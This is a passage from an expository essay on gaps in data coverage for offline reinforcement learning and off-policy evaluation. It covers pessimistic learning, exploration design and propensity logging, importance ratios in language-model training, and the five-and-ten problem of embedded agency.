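Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a model to propose actions similar to those in the data, adjusts the proposals slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It was the only method they tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. When the data came from an expert, imitating the expert worked better.

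### How much coverage does learning need?

Theorists usually measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. For each combination of state and action, they divide how often it occurs under a policy by how often it occurs in the data, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. In the clinic, the policy "B for mild, A for severe" has a coefficient of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The coefficient for "B for everyone" is infinite because the data contain no severe patients on B.

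Early guarantees required a finite coefficient for every policy the learner might consider. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this requirement is often too restrictive and describes the shift to single-policy coverage, which requires the data to cover only the policy the learner is compared with, usually the best one. New results still rely on single-policy coverage. For example, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies learning with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and assumes that the data cover the best policy under that penalty.

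We may not know whether the data cover the best policy. In the clinic, either of these two policies could be the best, depending on how severe patients would respond to B. The best policy's coefficient is therefore either 2 or infinite, and we can't tell which from the records.

If the best policy's coefficient is infinite, a learner can't guarantee coming close to that policy, but it may still be able to guarantee a better result than the behavior policy. For example, even if "B for everyone" is best, the clinic's records are enough to show that "B for mild, A for severe" beats its present practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behavior policy in this case.

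### Why pessimism helps

Single-policy coverage can be enough if the learner is pessimistic, meaning that it ranks policies by a lower bound on their value instead of by their estimated value. Let L be a valid lower bound. Then

V(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(best) = V(best) − gap(best),

where the gap is how far the best policy's lower bound falls below its true value. The first step holds because L is a valid bound, and the second because the learner chose the policy with the highest L. The loss is therefore at most the gap for the best policy. Poor data on other policies can't make it any larger, whereas a learner that maximizes plain estimates can lose a lot because of one overrated policy.

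Suppose the agent in the first example subtracts 0.4, or two standard deviations, from its estimate for each unrecorded action. Its chance of choosing one of these over the recorded action falls from 97.5% to 6%. But it will also reject good actions. If an unrecorded action had a true value of 0.9, its reduced estimate would fall below 0.6 about 69% of the time.

Deciding how much to subtract is harder. The example gave the standard deviation as 0.2, but how wrong a model is about an action can't be measured from data that lack that action. One common approach is to train several models and subtract more where they disagree. Li, who uses this method, calls it a heuristic and warns that disagreement among decision trees is not a calibrated measure of confidence. The models may all make the same mistake. Assuming the worst possible reward is always safe, but it can rule out nearly every new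 action.

### When good coverage is not enough

Long sequences can defeat a learner even with apparently good data. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, suppose that the value of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the data cover every direction in the space of features as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary regression then works well. For H decisions in a row, they prove that some problems require at least on the order of

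(d/2)^H

records to estimate a policy's value to within a fixed error. With 10 features and 20 decisions, (d/2)^H is about 95 trillion. The reason is that each step back from the last decision can multiply the error. If it doubles each time, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1,000 after 20 steps.

Data can cover every feature direction without containing the actions that the target policy takes, so this condition is weaker than positivity. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask whether full coverage of states and actions would be enough. In their example, every policy has a coefficient of at most 16, and the learner knows that every policy's value function is one of two candidates. The number of records needed to find a good policy still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be enormous.

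Learning is hard in this example because the data cover too much. They include states that no policy can reach, and the learner can't easily tell which patterns apply to the reachable ones. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for data that real policies could have produced. The number of records needed then grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the planning horizon. These are limits on estimation rather than identification, because with finitely many states and actions, unlimited data would reveal the best policy.

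Many guarantees also assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying a Q-learning update to any of the learner's candidate functions gives a function that is also in the candidate set. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show that Bellman completeness is still not enough when the data cover only the best policy.

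In one example, the learner first chooses between two actions with almost equal immediate rewards. The slightly better action leads to a state where the recorded action earns the full later reward. The other leads to a state where only one of two unrecorded actions earns it. Both states are equally valuable to someone who knows what to do there, so knowing their values doesn't help with the first choice. But a learner that picks the worse action then has to guess between two untried actions.

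Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that make learning feasible, such as a clear gap between the best action and the next best. They give the first guarantee on the amount of data needed by Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used pessimistic method, when it uses function approximation instead of a table.

### Three remedies compared

Sachdeva and colleagues compared practical remedies for single decisions. One dataset consisted of images in ten classes, where an action is a guess at the class and a correct guess earns a reward. The other was credit-card data in which some of the recorded features served as actions and rewards. They set every logging probability below 0.01 to zero and made the logging policy increasingly selective, so that more and more actions had no support. The remedies were as follows:

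- **Restricting actions** forbids every unsupported action.
- **Extrapolating rewards** fills in the missing rewards, either with the lowest possible reward or with an outcome model's predictions.
- **Restricting policies** limits the average probability that a policy gives to unsupported actions, but allows it to take some.

Plain importance weighting got worse on both datasets as support shrank, and shifting the reward scale from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] made it much worse. Restricting actions also did poorly, and Sachdeva and colleagues suspect this is because it often ruled out the best action. Filling in predicted rewards usually worked better than assuming the lowest reward. Only policy restriction and the doubly robust method did well on both datasets, and the doubly robust method needed a good outcome model to do so.

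Policy restriction adds a constant k to every recorded reward, which raises a policy's estimate by k times its mean weight. Policies that avoid unsupported actions gain the most. Suppose the clinic scores failure as −1 and recovery as 0. The plain estimates are −0.24 for "B for everyone" and −0.38 for "B for mild, A for severe", so the first looks better. With k = 1, they become 0.56 and 0.62, and the order reverses, as it does for any k above 0.7.

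The choice of k therefore matters, and it again requires a guess about untried actions. Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways of making that guess against an ideal selector that had access to the reward of every action. The table gives the resulting accuracy on new images, in percent.

| Unsupported actions | Ideal selector | Guess from the rarest recorded actions | Guess from an outcome model | Assume the lowest reward |
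|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 88.4 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| 69% | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| 81% | 85.2 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 83.5 |

The paper's caption labels these figures error rates, but they appear to be accuracies, since the ideal selector always has the highest figure or ties for it. All three guesses worked fairly well here, but they might not where untried actions differ more from the recorded ones.

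### Language models and old outputs

A language model is also a policy. The case is the text so far, and the actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt and a grader scores them. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes the tokens in responses with positive advantages more likely and those in responses with negative advantages less likely.

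The model keeps writing new responses, which can reveal many of its mistakes. But these responses often come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its model, describes generating a large batch of responses and using it for several updates, so after the first update, the rest of the batch comes from an older version of the model.

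The importance ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000. *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains that such extreme ratios make plain importance sampling impractical, so developers usually limit them. Suppose the older model sampled a token with probability 0.01 and the current model gives it probability 0.05, so its ratio is 5. The table shows how much weight this token gets in the next update.

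| Treatment of the ratio | Weight if the response scored above average | Weight if it scored below average |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 | 5 |
| Clipping to the range 0.8–1.2, as in DeepSeek's type of objective | 0 | 5 |
| Truncation at 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Masking (dropping) ratios above 2 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping stops rewarding the model for making a good token more likely once its probability has risen by 20%. Truncation counts the token as if its current probability were only 0.02. Even an unlimited ratio for each token doesn't account for how the update changed the probability of the text before that token. None of these methods exactly maximizes the current model's expected score.

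DeepSeek also drops responses with negative advantages when the current model has moved too far from the one that generated them. It reports more stable training in some settings, but the remaining data underrepresent failures.

A mismatch can arise even without old outputs, because developers often generate text with one program and train the model with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that corrections based on ratios and on rejecting outlying responses could come close to the results of training without a mismatch.

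### Tokens that the sampler never picks

Importance sampling ratios can't fix a mismatch when some sampling probabilities are exactly zero. Many systems generate text with top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. *DeepSeek-V3.2* notes that excluding the other tokens avoids training on extremely unlikely ones but violates the principles of importance sampling.

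If the sampler keeps 99% of the full model's probability at each token, a 1,000-token response drawn from the full model has a 0.99^1,000 chance, or about 0.004%, of containing no discarded tokens. Almost all such responses therefore have zero probability under the sampler.

Training can still change the probability of a discarded token. Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the sampler discards the last one. The others then have sampling probabilities of about 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, show that giving every sampled token the same advantage c changes each token's score inside the model, on average, in proportion to

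c × (sampling probability − model probability).

Without truncation, this average is zero. With truncation, the discarded token's score changes by −0.05c. If c is negative, the token becomes more likely even though it was never sampled and so received no feedback. Multiplying by the exact importance ratio, which is 0.95 for every token the sampler kept, only shrinks the change by 5%.

Advantages sum to zero across a group of responses, but not necessarily across their tokens. If a correct response has 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.5, and a wrong one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the average per token is −0.25. Long responses fail more often, so training can keep pushing probability towards tokens the sampler discards.

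In tests on a small model, Wang, Steeves and Liu found that importance ratios removed only 2% of this drift. When they counted overlong responses as failures and made no correction, accuracy on new math problems fell to zero within 50 updates.

One remedy, which DeepSeek uses, is to apply the sampler's restriction during training too, so that the model's probabilities cover only the tokens the sampler kept. This restores positivity by changing the estimand, since training now improves the truncated policy instead of the full one. That is reasonable if users will also get truncated sampling. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead turns truncation off, which gives every token some chance of being sampled, though that chance may be tiny.

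Wang, Steeves and Liu tried both on a larger model that started with 78.7% accuracy. After ten updates, accuracy was 75.3% without a correction, 84.2% with the restriction applied during training and 84.0% without truncation. Part of the improvement may be recovery, because the starting model had already gone through 20 uncorrected updates. They also surveyed frameworks, technical reports and published training recipes. Of the 55 with a disclosed training sampling method, seven used a mismatched sampler without correcting for it.

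## How much randomization makes later evaluation possible?

A company or clinic that expects to evaluate new policies later can prevent gaps in its records by making some decisions at random. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability ε, the system picks uniformly from all K available actions, and otherwise it takes the action it currently ranks highest. Every action then has a propensity of at least ε/K in every kind of case, so positivity holds for any target policy that chooses among those actions. The system can also compute each propensity exactly, but it has to record the number when it acts, because the top-ranked action may change the next day.

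### The price of exploration

Suppose a news site has ten articles. It picks one at random on 10% of visits and shows its favored article on the rest, so each of the other nine has a propensity of 0.1/10 = 0.01. To evaluate a policy that always shows one particular article of those nine, an analyst gives a weight of 100 to the 1% of records where that article was shown and 0 to the rest. The second moment of the weight is 0.01 × 100² = 100, so the standard error is about √(100/n) times the typical size of the reward (its root mean square). With 10,000 records, the standard error is about a tenth of that size.

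| Random choices | Propensity of a non-favored action | Second moment of the weight | Standard error with 10,000 records, relative to the typical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, among all ten articles | 0.01 | 100 | 10% |
| 1%, among all ten | 0.001 | 1,000 | 32% |
| 10%, among three plausible ones | 0.033 | 30 | 5.5% |
| 1%, among three plausible ones | 0.0033 | 300 | 17% |

If visitors click on the favored article 5% of the time and on the ten articles 3% of the time on average, exploring on 10% of visits loses 0.2 clicks per 100 visits, or 20 clicks over 10,000 visits. Exploring on 1% loses 2 clicks over the same period, but the site then needs 100,000 visits to get the same precision, which brings the loss back to 20 clicks. A lower rate spreads the loss over a longer time without reducing it. Confining exploration to three plausible articles reduces the loss but leaves the other seven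 unsupported.

Evaluation needs less data when the new policy resembles the old one. If the new policy shows the favored article to 90% of visitors and another of the ten to the rest, the second moment under 10% exploration falls from 100 to about 11.

Guaranteed limits on error can be much larger than standard errors. Agarwal and Kakade's lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (2019) give two such limits for rewards between 0 and 1. With 10,000 records and a largest weight of 100, the limit that uses only the largest weight is 1.36 at 95% confidence, which is useless. The limit that also uses the variance is at most about 0.30. A better estimator can't always avoid the error that large weights cause. Wang's *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* presents a lower bound on the worst-case squared error of every estimator, and this bound grows with the average squared weight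 when cases vary widely and the analyst assumes little about rewards.

The same exploration data can be used to evaluate many policies. An A/B test runs each policy on its own random share of users, so it needs more users for every policy added. With exploration data, the guaranteed bound on the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of evaluating a billion policies with the data needed for 21 A/B tests.

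### Which actions to randomize

Uniform randomization is the safest design only when the designer knows nothing about the rewards or the policies to be evaluated. In a simulation with 10,000 actions, Douglas and colleagues found that 1,000 records from the ten actions with the highest estimated rewards were as informative as 100,000 records collected uniformly across all actions. The narrow design suited this target policy because the policy also used the ten best actions.

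If the designer knows the target policy π and the average rewards μ, and each reward is 0 or 1, the best unbiased design makes each propensity proportional to π × √μ. Suppose visitors click on one article 90% of the time and on another 10% of the time, and the target policy shows the first article to only 10% of visitors. The best design shows the first article to 25% of visitors. Compared with running the target policy itself, this reduces the variance of the estimate by about a quarter and raises the click rate during data collection from 18% to 30%.

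In practice, rewards are uncertain, and a design that omits actions creates a bias that more data won't remove. Douglas and colleagues also simulated 100,000 actions and a target policy that used the best 200. When they logged only the actions with the highest estimated rewards, the best number to include was 181 with 1,000 records and 249 with 100,000 records. A larger sample reduces the variance, so it makes sense to cover more actions to reduce the bias.

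### What the system must record

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues built a Microsoft system called the Decision Service to prevent logging mistakes they had seen in practice. For each decision, it records:

- the context as it was at that moment, including the available actions;
- the action the system chose, and its probability;
- the reward, matched to the decision after a fixed waiting time;
- the version of the policy and the information needed to reproduce the random draw.

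The fixed waiting time matters because some rewards arrive faster than others. If quick clicks enter the data before slower rewards, clickbait looks better than it is.

Overrides are a more serious problem. Suppose the software picks a sports article with a propensity of 0.01, and an editor replaces it with breaking news. If the log pairs the breaking news with the sports article's propensity, a click on it gets a weight of 100, even though the editor would have shown it whatever the software picked. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated overrides in 10% of the training records, the estimate of a policy's performance was off by a factor of three. With correct records, the discrepancy was always within 5%.

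### Early systems at Yahoo and Microsoft

In November 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to some visitors to its front page, which produced about 40 million records with around 20 articles available at a time. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used these records to test other algorithms by a method called replay. Replay goes through the log in order and keeps a record only if the new algorithm would have picked the article that the visitor saw. With 20 articles, it keeps about 1 record in 20. Replay can also test algorithms that learn, because they update using only the records that replay keeps.

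Click rates from replay closely matched those from live traffic. Unrecorded business rules affected the live results for learning algorithms, but by a similar proportion for each algorithm on a given day, so comparisons between algorithms remained reliable.

Microsoft's Bing randomized the score an ad needed to appear in a prominent position, rather than the ads themselves. It multiplied the required score by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) used 22 million search pages to predict the effects of other thresholds. The predictions matched a live test with thresholds 18% lower. Randomizing slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

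They also reported the uncertainty from too few records separately from the uncertainty from too little randomization, which helps readers decide whether to collect more data or change the experiment.

Microsoft's MSN home page later used the Decision Service with ε set to 33%. In a two-week test on one part of the page, the service raised the click rate by more than 25% over the editors' ordering. Such heavy exploration was probably acceptable because editors had already selected every article the service could show.

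### Current practice

Netflix still sets aside a small fraction of its traffic for randomized choices of artwork and video previews, and records the exact propensities. In *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) call this the most important ingredient in making offline results track online ones. For video previews, offline estimates and a live test ranked three models in the same order. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the top two models differed by 0.006 percentage points in the live test. The design makes positivity true for the images and previews it randomizes, which is a narrower claim than the paper's statement that it leaves no positivity assumptions to defend.

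*ACT* (2025) describes a form of exploration that disrupts users less than fully shuffling a recommendation panel. On a small fraction of requests, the system shows two random items from those it has already nominated.

Many systems don't record propensities. According to *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026), calculating them takes a lot of computation when a catalog is large, and many systems can draw a random item without calculating its probability. The paper proposes recording one item that the system could have shown but didn't, together with its probability relative to the item shown. If the unshown item was half as likely, the system had a 2/3 chance of showing the item it did, given that it showed one of the two. With many such pairs, researchers can estimate the effect of a feature such as a friendly tone, as it occurs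 in the content the algorithm produces. Some language-model services return the probabilities of their responses, which makes the method possible for chatbots.

Advertising systems can be harder to randomize cleanly because auctions, filters and business rules alter the ranking model's choice. In the Meta paper *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) report that propensities in such systems are typically neither recorded nor well defined. They predict rewards with a model and estimate what share of each candidate policy's choices would be rare or absent in the logs. If that share is too large, they recommend a live A/B test.

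### Why learning algorithms erode support

A learning algorithm usually explores less as the evidence for one action grows. Suppose the news site sets ε to 1/t at its t-th decision. After a million decisions, it would have made about 14 random choices and tried each non-favored article once or twice. The weighted estimate for one of those articles would have a standard error more than twice the typical reward. If each of those articles had a constant propensity of 0.01 instead, the site would have tried each one about 10,000 times, and the standard error would be 1% of the typical reward. Some algorithms don't randomize at all, so at each decision every action but one has a propensity of zero.

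Adaptive choices also distort simple averages. Suppose a doctor tries a drug with a true recovery rate of 0.5 on one patient, and tries it on a second only if the first recovers. Half the time, the first patient doesn't recover and the recorded rate stays at 0. The other half, it averages 0.75. The expected recorded rate is 0.375, which is too low because the doctor stops after an initial failure, so no later recovery can raise the average. Weighting each record by the propensity at the time would remove this bias, but only if the doctor kept some chance of trying the drug again after a failure.

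A minimum propensity keeps that chance open. With a minimum of 0.01, no weight can exceed 100, and ten actions require the system to take non-favored actions at least 9% of the time. With 1,000 actions, a minimum of 0.01 is impossible because the probabilities would add up to 10, so the designer has to accept larger weights, a shorter list of actions, or an assumption such as the embeddings described earlier. (An agent that explores against its own prediction of what it will do faces a further problem, which belongs to decision theory.)

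The minimum level of randomization may have to be permanent, because old data goes out of date. On MSN, a policy trained on one day's data got 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on the next day's data. Two days after the training day, it got 46% as many as a policy trained on data from that day.

### What a fixed cutoff can reveal

Many systems follow a fixed rule, such as offering a coupon to every customer with a score above a cutoff. The local comparison described earlier, from *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, can identify the coupon's effect for customers at the cutoff, but the analyst has to know the rule well enough to calculate whether it would offer similar customers a coupon.

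To evaluate any other policy, Narita and colleagues also assume that the difference in average reward between two actions is the same for everyone. Then, if one cutoff separates action A from B and another separates B from C, they can add the two effects to get the difference between A and C.

Suppose the clinic scores severity from 0 to 100, with patients spread evenly, and gives B to everyone below 60 and A to everyone else. At the cutoff, B's recovery rate is 7 percentage points higher than A's. The analyst doesn't know that this advantage falls by half a percentage point for each extra point of severity.

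| New policy | Predicted change in the clinic's recovery rate | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Give B to patients below 65 | +0.35 points | +0.29 points |
| Give B to everyone | +2.8 points | −1.2 points |

The method is therefore much more reliable for evaluating a slight change in the cutoff than for evaluating its removal. Narita and colleagues applied it to a coupon policy at Mercari, an online marketplace, and predicted that offering coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. That prediction is most convincing for customers close to the existing cutoff.

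### When to leave an action untried

A small exploration rate can still do a lot of harm in a large system. If a service makes 10 million decisions a day and gives a dangerous action a propensity of 0.01, it takes that action 100,000 times a day. If the action seriously harms one person in 1,000, it harms 100 people a day. Designers should therefore limit the total number of trials as well as the rate, and shouldn't randomize an action if harming even one person in that way would be unacceptable. Li, Chu and colleagues acknowledge that uniform randomization may be unrealistic in risk-sensitive applications. Bottou and colleagues say some advertising policies are not worth exploring because they are known to attract fraud.

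The need for consent also limits exploration. A website can shuffle articles without asking each visitor, but a doctor should not randomize a risky treatment without the patient's agreement. Patients who refuse have a propensity of zero for the experimental drug, so a trial's results apply to them only if they would respond to it as the volunteers do.

Exploration also can't show the effects of actions that were never available. MSN could choose randomly among the articles its editors had selected, but it couldn't learn how visitors would respond to an article the editors had rejected, whatever value of ε it used.

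Leaving an action untested is reasonable when no plausible result would change the decision, or when the test could irreversibly harm the people at risk. The clinic can still benefit from giving B to all mild patients without testing it on severe ones. But it may also miss a better treatment for severe patients. Suppose the clinic treats 1,000 severe patients a year and gives B to 100 volunteers chosen at random. If B's recovery rate in severe patients is 0.1, compared with 0.3 on A, about 20 fewer patients recover during the experiment. If B's rate is 0.5, about 20 more recover, and switching all severe patients to B would then lead to about 200 more recoveries every year than keeping them on A.

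## Is an agent's own untaken action the same kind of gap?

Suppose an agent that cares only about money must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but it is hard to write a program that reaches this answer by reasoning about itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this "five-and-ten problem" to show what can go wrong when an agent is part of the world it reasons about and can predict its own behavior.

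Suppose the agent values each action by its expected payoff conditional on taking it, and is certain that it will take the $5. The probability that it takes the $10 is then zero, and its expected payoff from doing so is 0/0, as was the recovery rate of severe patients on drug B. In both cases, any number satisfies the general definition of a conditional expectation, but the agent needs to fill one in to act.

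| The agent is certain it will take | Value it fills in for the other bill | Bill it then takes | Was it right about itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 | Yes |
| $5 | $8 | $10 | No |
| $10 | $0 | $10 | Yes |
| $10 | $12 | $5 | No |

In the top row, the agent takes the worse bill, as it predicted it would, and never sees evidence that the $10 was worth more than nothing.

### When every "if" is true

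An agent that reasons by proof can make the same mistake in another way. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that has the source code for itself and its world, which pays out whichever bill the program takes. The program searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a higher payoff than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. If the program searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

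The reason is that in standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The program's search succeeds, so it takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
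4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

Under Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, you can prove a statement if you can prove that it is true if it is provable. Step 4 establishes this for P, so P has a proof and the program takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

Probability theory gives the agent no value for taking the $10, while logic gives it too many, since "if the program takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if the program takes the $10, it gets $0" are both provable. The program's choice can then depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. A program that tries short proofs first would take the $10 in this simple world. But if the world were a more complicated program with the same behavior, the shortest proof could be spurious.

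One proposed fix is the "chicken rule", under which a program that proves it will take some action does something else instead. If its proofs are reliable, it can then never prove in advance which bill it will take. But a spurious proof may not need to establish that first. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. The agent might use brain scans to prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. If it chose 10, it would have to picture both numbers, and from that contradiction it could prove anything about what would happen if it chose 10.

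### What the two gaps share

Both gaps leave a value undetermined because the action has probability zero. The agent's $0 value for taking the $10 fits everything that ever happens to the agent, just as Dawid and Constantinou's function W_o fits all the data from the untreated regime. A value that is too low can also last forever in both cases. An agent that undervalues the $10 never takes the bill, so it never finds out what the bill is worth, as it would if it overvalued it. Filling in zero for severe patients on B has the same effect if the clinic's director acts on it.

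The remedies are also similar. If an agent explores by taking the $10 1% of the time, its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is (0.01 × $10) / 0.01 = $10, which is correct. An agent could instead assume a model in which its payoff depends only on which bill it takes. Causal decision theory does roughly this by evaluating each action as if something outside the agent's reasoning had set it.

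Finally, the agent could accept that the $10 might be worth anything from $0 to $10. If it then ranked actions by their lower bounds, as a pessimistic learner does, it would take the $5 forever, whereas ranking them by their upper bounds would make it try the $10. Pessimism is useful for a learner that can't collect new data, but this agent could learn what the $10 is worth from one trial, which would cost at most $5.

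### Does the missing outcome exist?

The clinic's missing recovery rate, u, is a fact about severe patients, and treating some of them with B would reveal it. If a deterministic program always takes the $5 in a given situation, no run of that program in that situation can show what happens when it takes the $10. Structural violations of positivity lie between these cases.

| Missing action | What prevents it | Could evidence reveal its result? |
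|---|---|---|
| B for severe patients | Habit | Yes, if some severe patients get B |
| Penicillin for allergic patients | A rule | Yes, though the rare exceptions may be unusual patients |
| Hysterectomy for a person born without a uterus | Anatomy | No, because there is no result to find |
| The $10 for a program that always takes the $5 | The program itself | Only from a different program, if the world treats both alike |

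The last row shows why the problem looks so easy to us. We imagine putting another program in the same position and see that it would get $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that imagining this already divides the world into an agent and everything else, a division the agent can't observe from inside. The substitution works here because the bill is worth $10 to whoever takes it. It might fail if someone had read the program's source code and responded to it. Using another hospital's results for the clinic has a similar weakness.

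Determinism alone doesn't make the program's case special. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the doctors' choice of A was also the only one compatible with those laws and the past, yet u still makes sense. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, argues that we evaluate options as if they were interventions from outside the causal order, considering a choice's effects but not its causes.

Schwarz gives the example of Jack, who can take a bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. It would be absurd to recommend the limousine on the grounds that he would be rich if he took it. A statistician would say that wealth confounds the comparison.

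In an informal version of the problem in the wiki entry *5-and-10*, the agent makes the same mistake. It reasons that it always maximizes money, so if it chose the $5, the $5 must be the larger amount, and it should therefore choose the $5. According to *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, an agent shouldn't infer an action's value from the fact that it chose the action.

### The agent's estimate sets its own propensities

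The clinic's analyst can guess any value of u without changing what the doctors did. But when the agent fills in a value for the $10, that value also determines how likely the agent is to take the $10, so it can't hold some values consistently. For example, an agent that values the $10 at $8 and chooses the higher value can't also be certain that it will take the $5.

The post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* notes that the bad outcome is also extremely unstable. If the agent gives any positive probability to taking the $10, even one in a billion, its conditional payoff for that action is exactly right. In the clinic, a propensity of one in a billion would identify u, but the doctors would need billions of severe patients to estimate u. The five-and-ten agent has no sampling error because the problem assumes it knows how its world works.

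The clinic's director is somewhere between the analyst and the agent. If the director sets u to zero and so keeps giving severe patients A, next year's records will have the same gap, but a new trial elsewhere could still change the director's mind.

### Uncertainty is not exploration

Real machines can malfunction, so an agent may never be completely certain what it will do. A small chance of error makes the conditional expectation defined, but the result can be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, the agent is broken, so going right looks disastrous even if the right path is better. The few allergic patients who get penicillin by mistake are poor evidence for a similar reason.

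Adding uncertainty only to the agent's beliefs is even worse. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier online presentation of the same material, a reader suggests giving each action a tiny probability. Garrabrant replies that the agent must then really take each action with that probability, or its uncertainty isn't justified. Similarly, entering a propensity of 0.01 for severe patients on B would make the weighting formula look usable without producing any severe patients on B.

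Garrabrant notes that an agent that keeps exploring in the real world will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. The agent could instead explore very rarely and simulate worlds in which its random draws came out differently. But this works only if nothing else in its environment learns from the simulated worlds. Otherwise, another agent might reward or punish it in one world for what it did in another.

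### When others respond to the policy

In a randomized drug trial, the coin flip affects a patient's recovery only by deciding which drug the patient gets. An agent's random exploration may affect the outcome in other ways. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants a guard who wouldn't steal, but might overlook a theft that happened only because of a random draw.

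Suppose the job is worth $100 and the goods are worth $50. An agent that steals only when it explores still gets the job, so it earns $150 when it steals and $100 when it doesn't. Its records of these earnings are correct, but if it adopts a policy of stealing because of them, the interviewer turns it down and it earns nothing. In a comment on Demski's *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017), Daniel Kokotajlo makes the same point about cooperation. If other people forgive a betrayal because it came from exploration, the conditional probability of forgiveness given betrayal is well defined but wrong for deliberate betrayals.

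The reason for the theft is a confounder here, since it affects both whether the agent steals and how others respond. A fair comparison would have to separate exploratory decisions from ordinary ones, but the propensity to steal is zero among the agent's ordinary decisions. Exploration therefore gives the agent positivity only if the agent ignores a variable it needs for exchangeability. A drug trial avoids this conflict because the coin flip that assigns treatment affects the outcome only through the treatment, so the analysis doesn't have to adjust for it.

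Something similar happens in ordinary off-policy evaluation. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy et al., 2026) studies people who change their characteristics in response to a policy, such as customers who pay off debt to qualify for a loan. Suppose a bank earns $100 on each loan to a low-debt customer, and half its past applicants had low debt. From their data, it would estimate that lending only to low-debt customers earns $50 per applicant. If the new rule leads another fifth of applicants to reduce their debt, and they repay as reliably as the others, the true figure is $70. Randomizing past loans wouldn't have revealed this difference, because it comes from how applicants respond to the new rule.

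Vo and colleagues address this problem by observing applicants before they adapt. The bank first makes a decision, then suggests a few changes to rejected applicants and tells them their chances of approval after each one. From the suggestions people accept, the bank estimates how hard they find it to change, and uses this to predict the applicants it would see under another policy. The method assumes that people consider only the suggested changes and that how much difficulty deters them follows a particular distribution. This method also fills a gap with a model, in this case a model of how people respond to the policy.

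### An agent that knows whether it is exploring

Exploration can also fail in the plain five-and-ten problem, where nobody reacts to the agent's policy. Suppose the agent usually takes the $5 but picks a bill at random 2% of the time. Its probability of taking the $10 is 0.01, and the payoff conditional on taking it is correctly $10. If the agent then receives a message that lets it infer it isn't exploring this time, its probability of taking the $10 falls to zero, and the conditional payoff is undefined again.

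If the agent ignored the message and relied on its earlier probabilities, it could miss other useful information, since the same message might also reveal that the $10 bill is counterfeit. Exploring only early in life doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent later knows that the exploratory period is over and has to assume that what it learned then still applies.

The clinic's analyst can safely leave the doctors' coin flips out of the adjustment, but an agent that reasons about itself may find it harder to leave out what it knows about its own exploration. Demski and Garrabrant say that exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will happen. They suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This would keep the agent's choices uncertain, but it wouldn't help the security guard, whose interviewer distinguishes exploration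 from ordinary behavior.

### Conditional oracles

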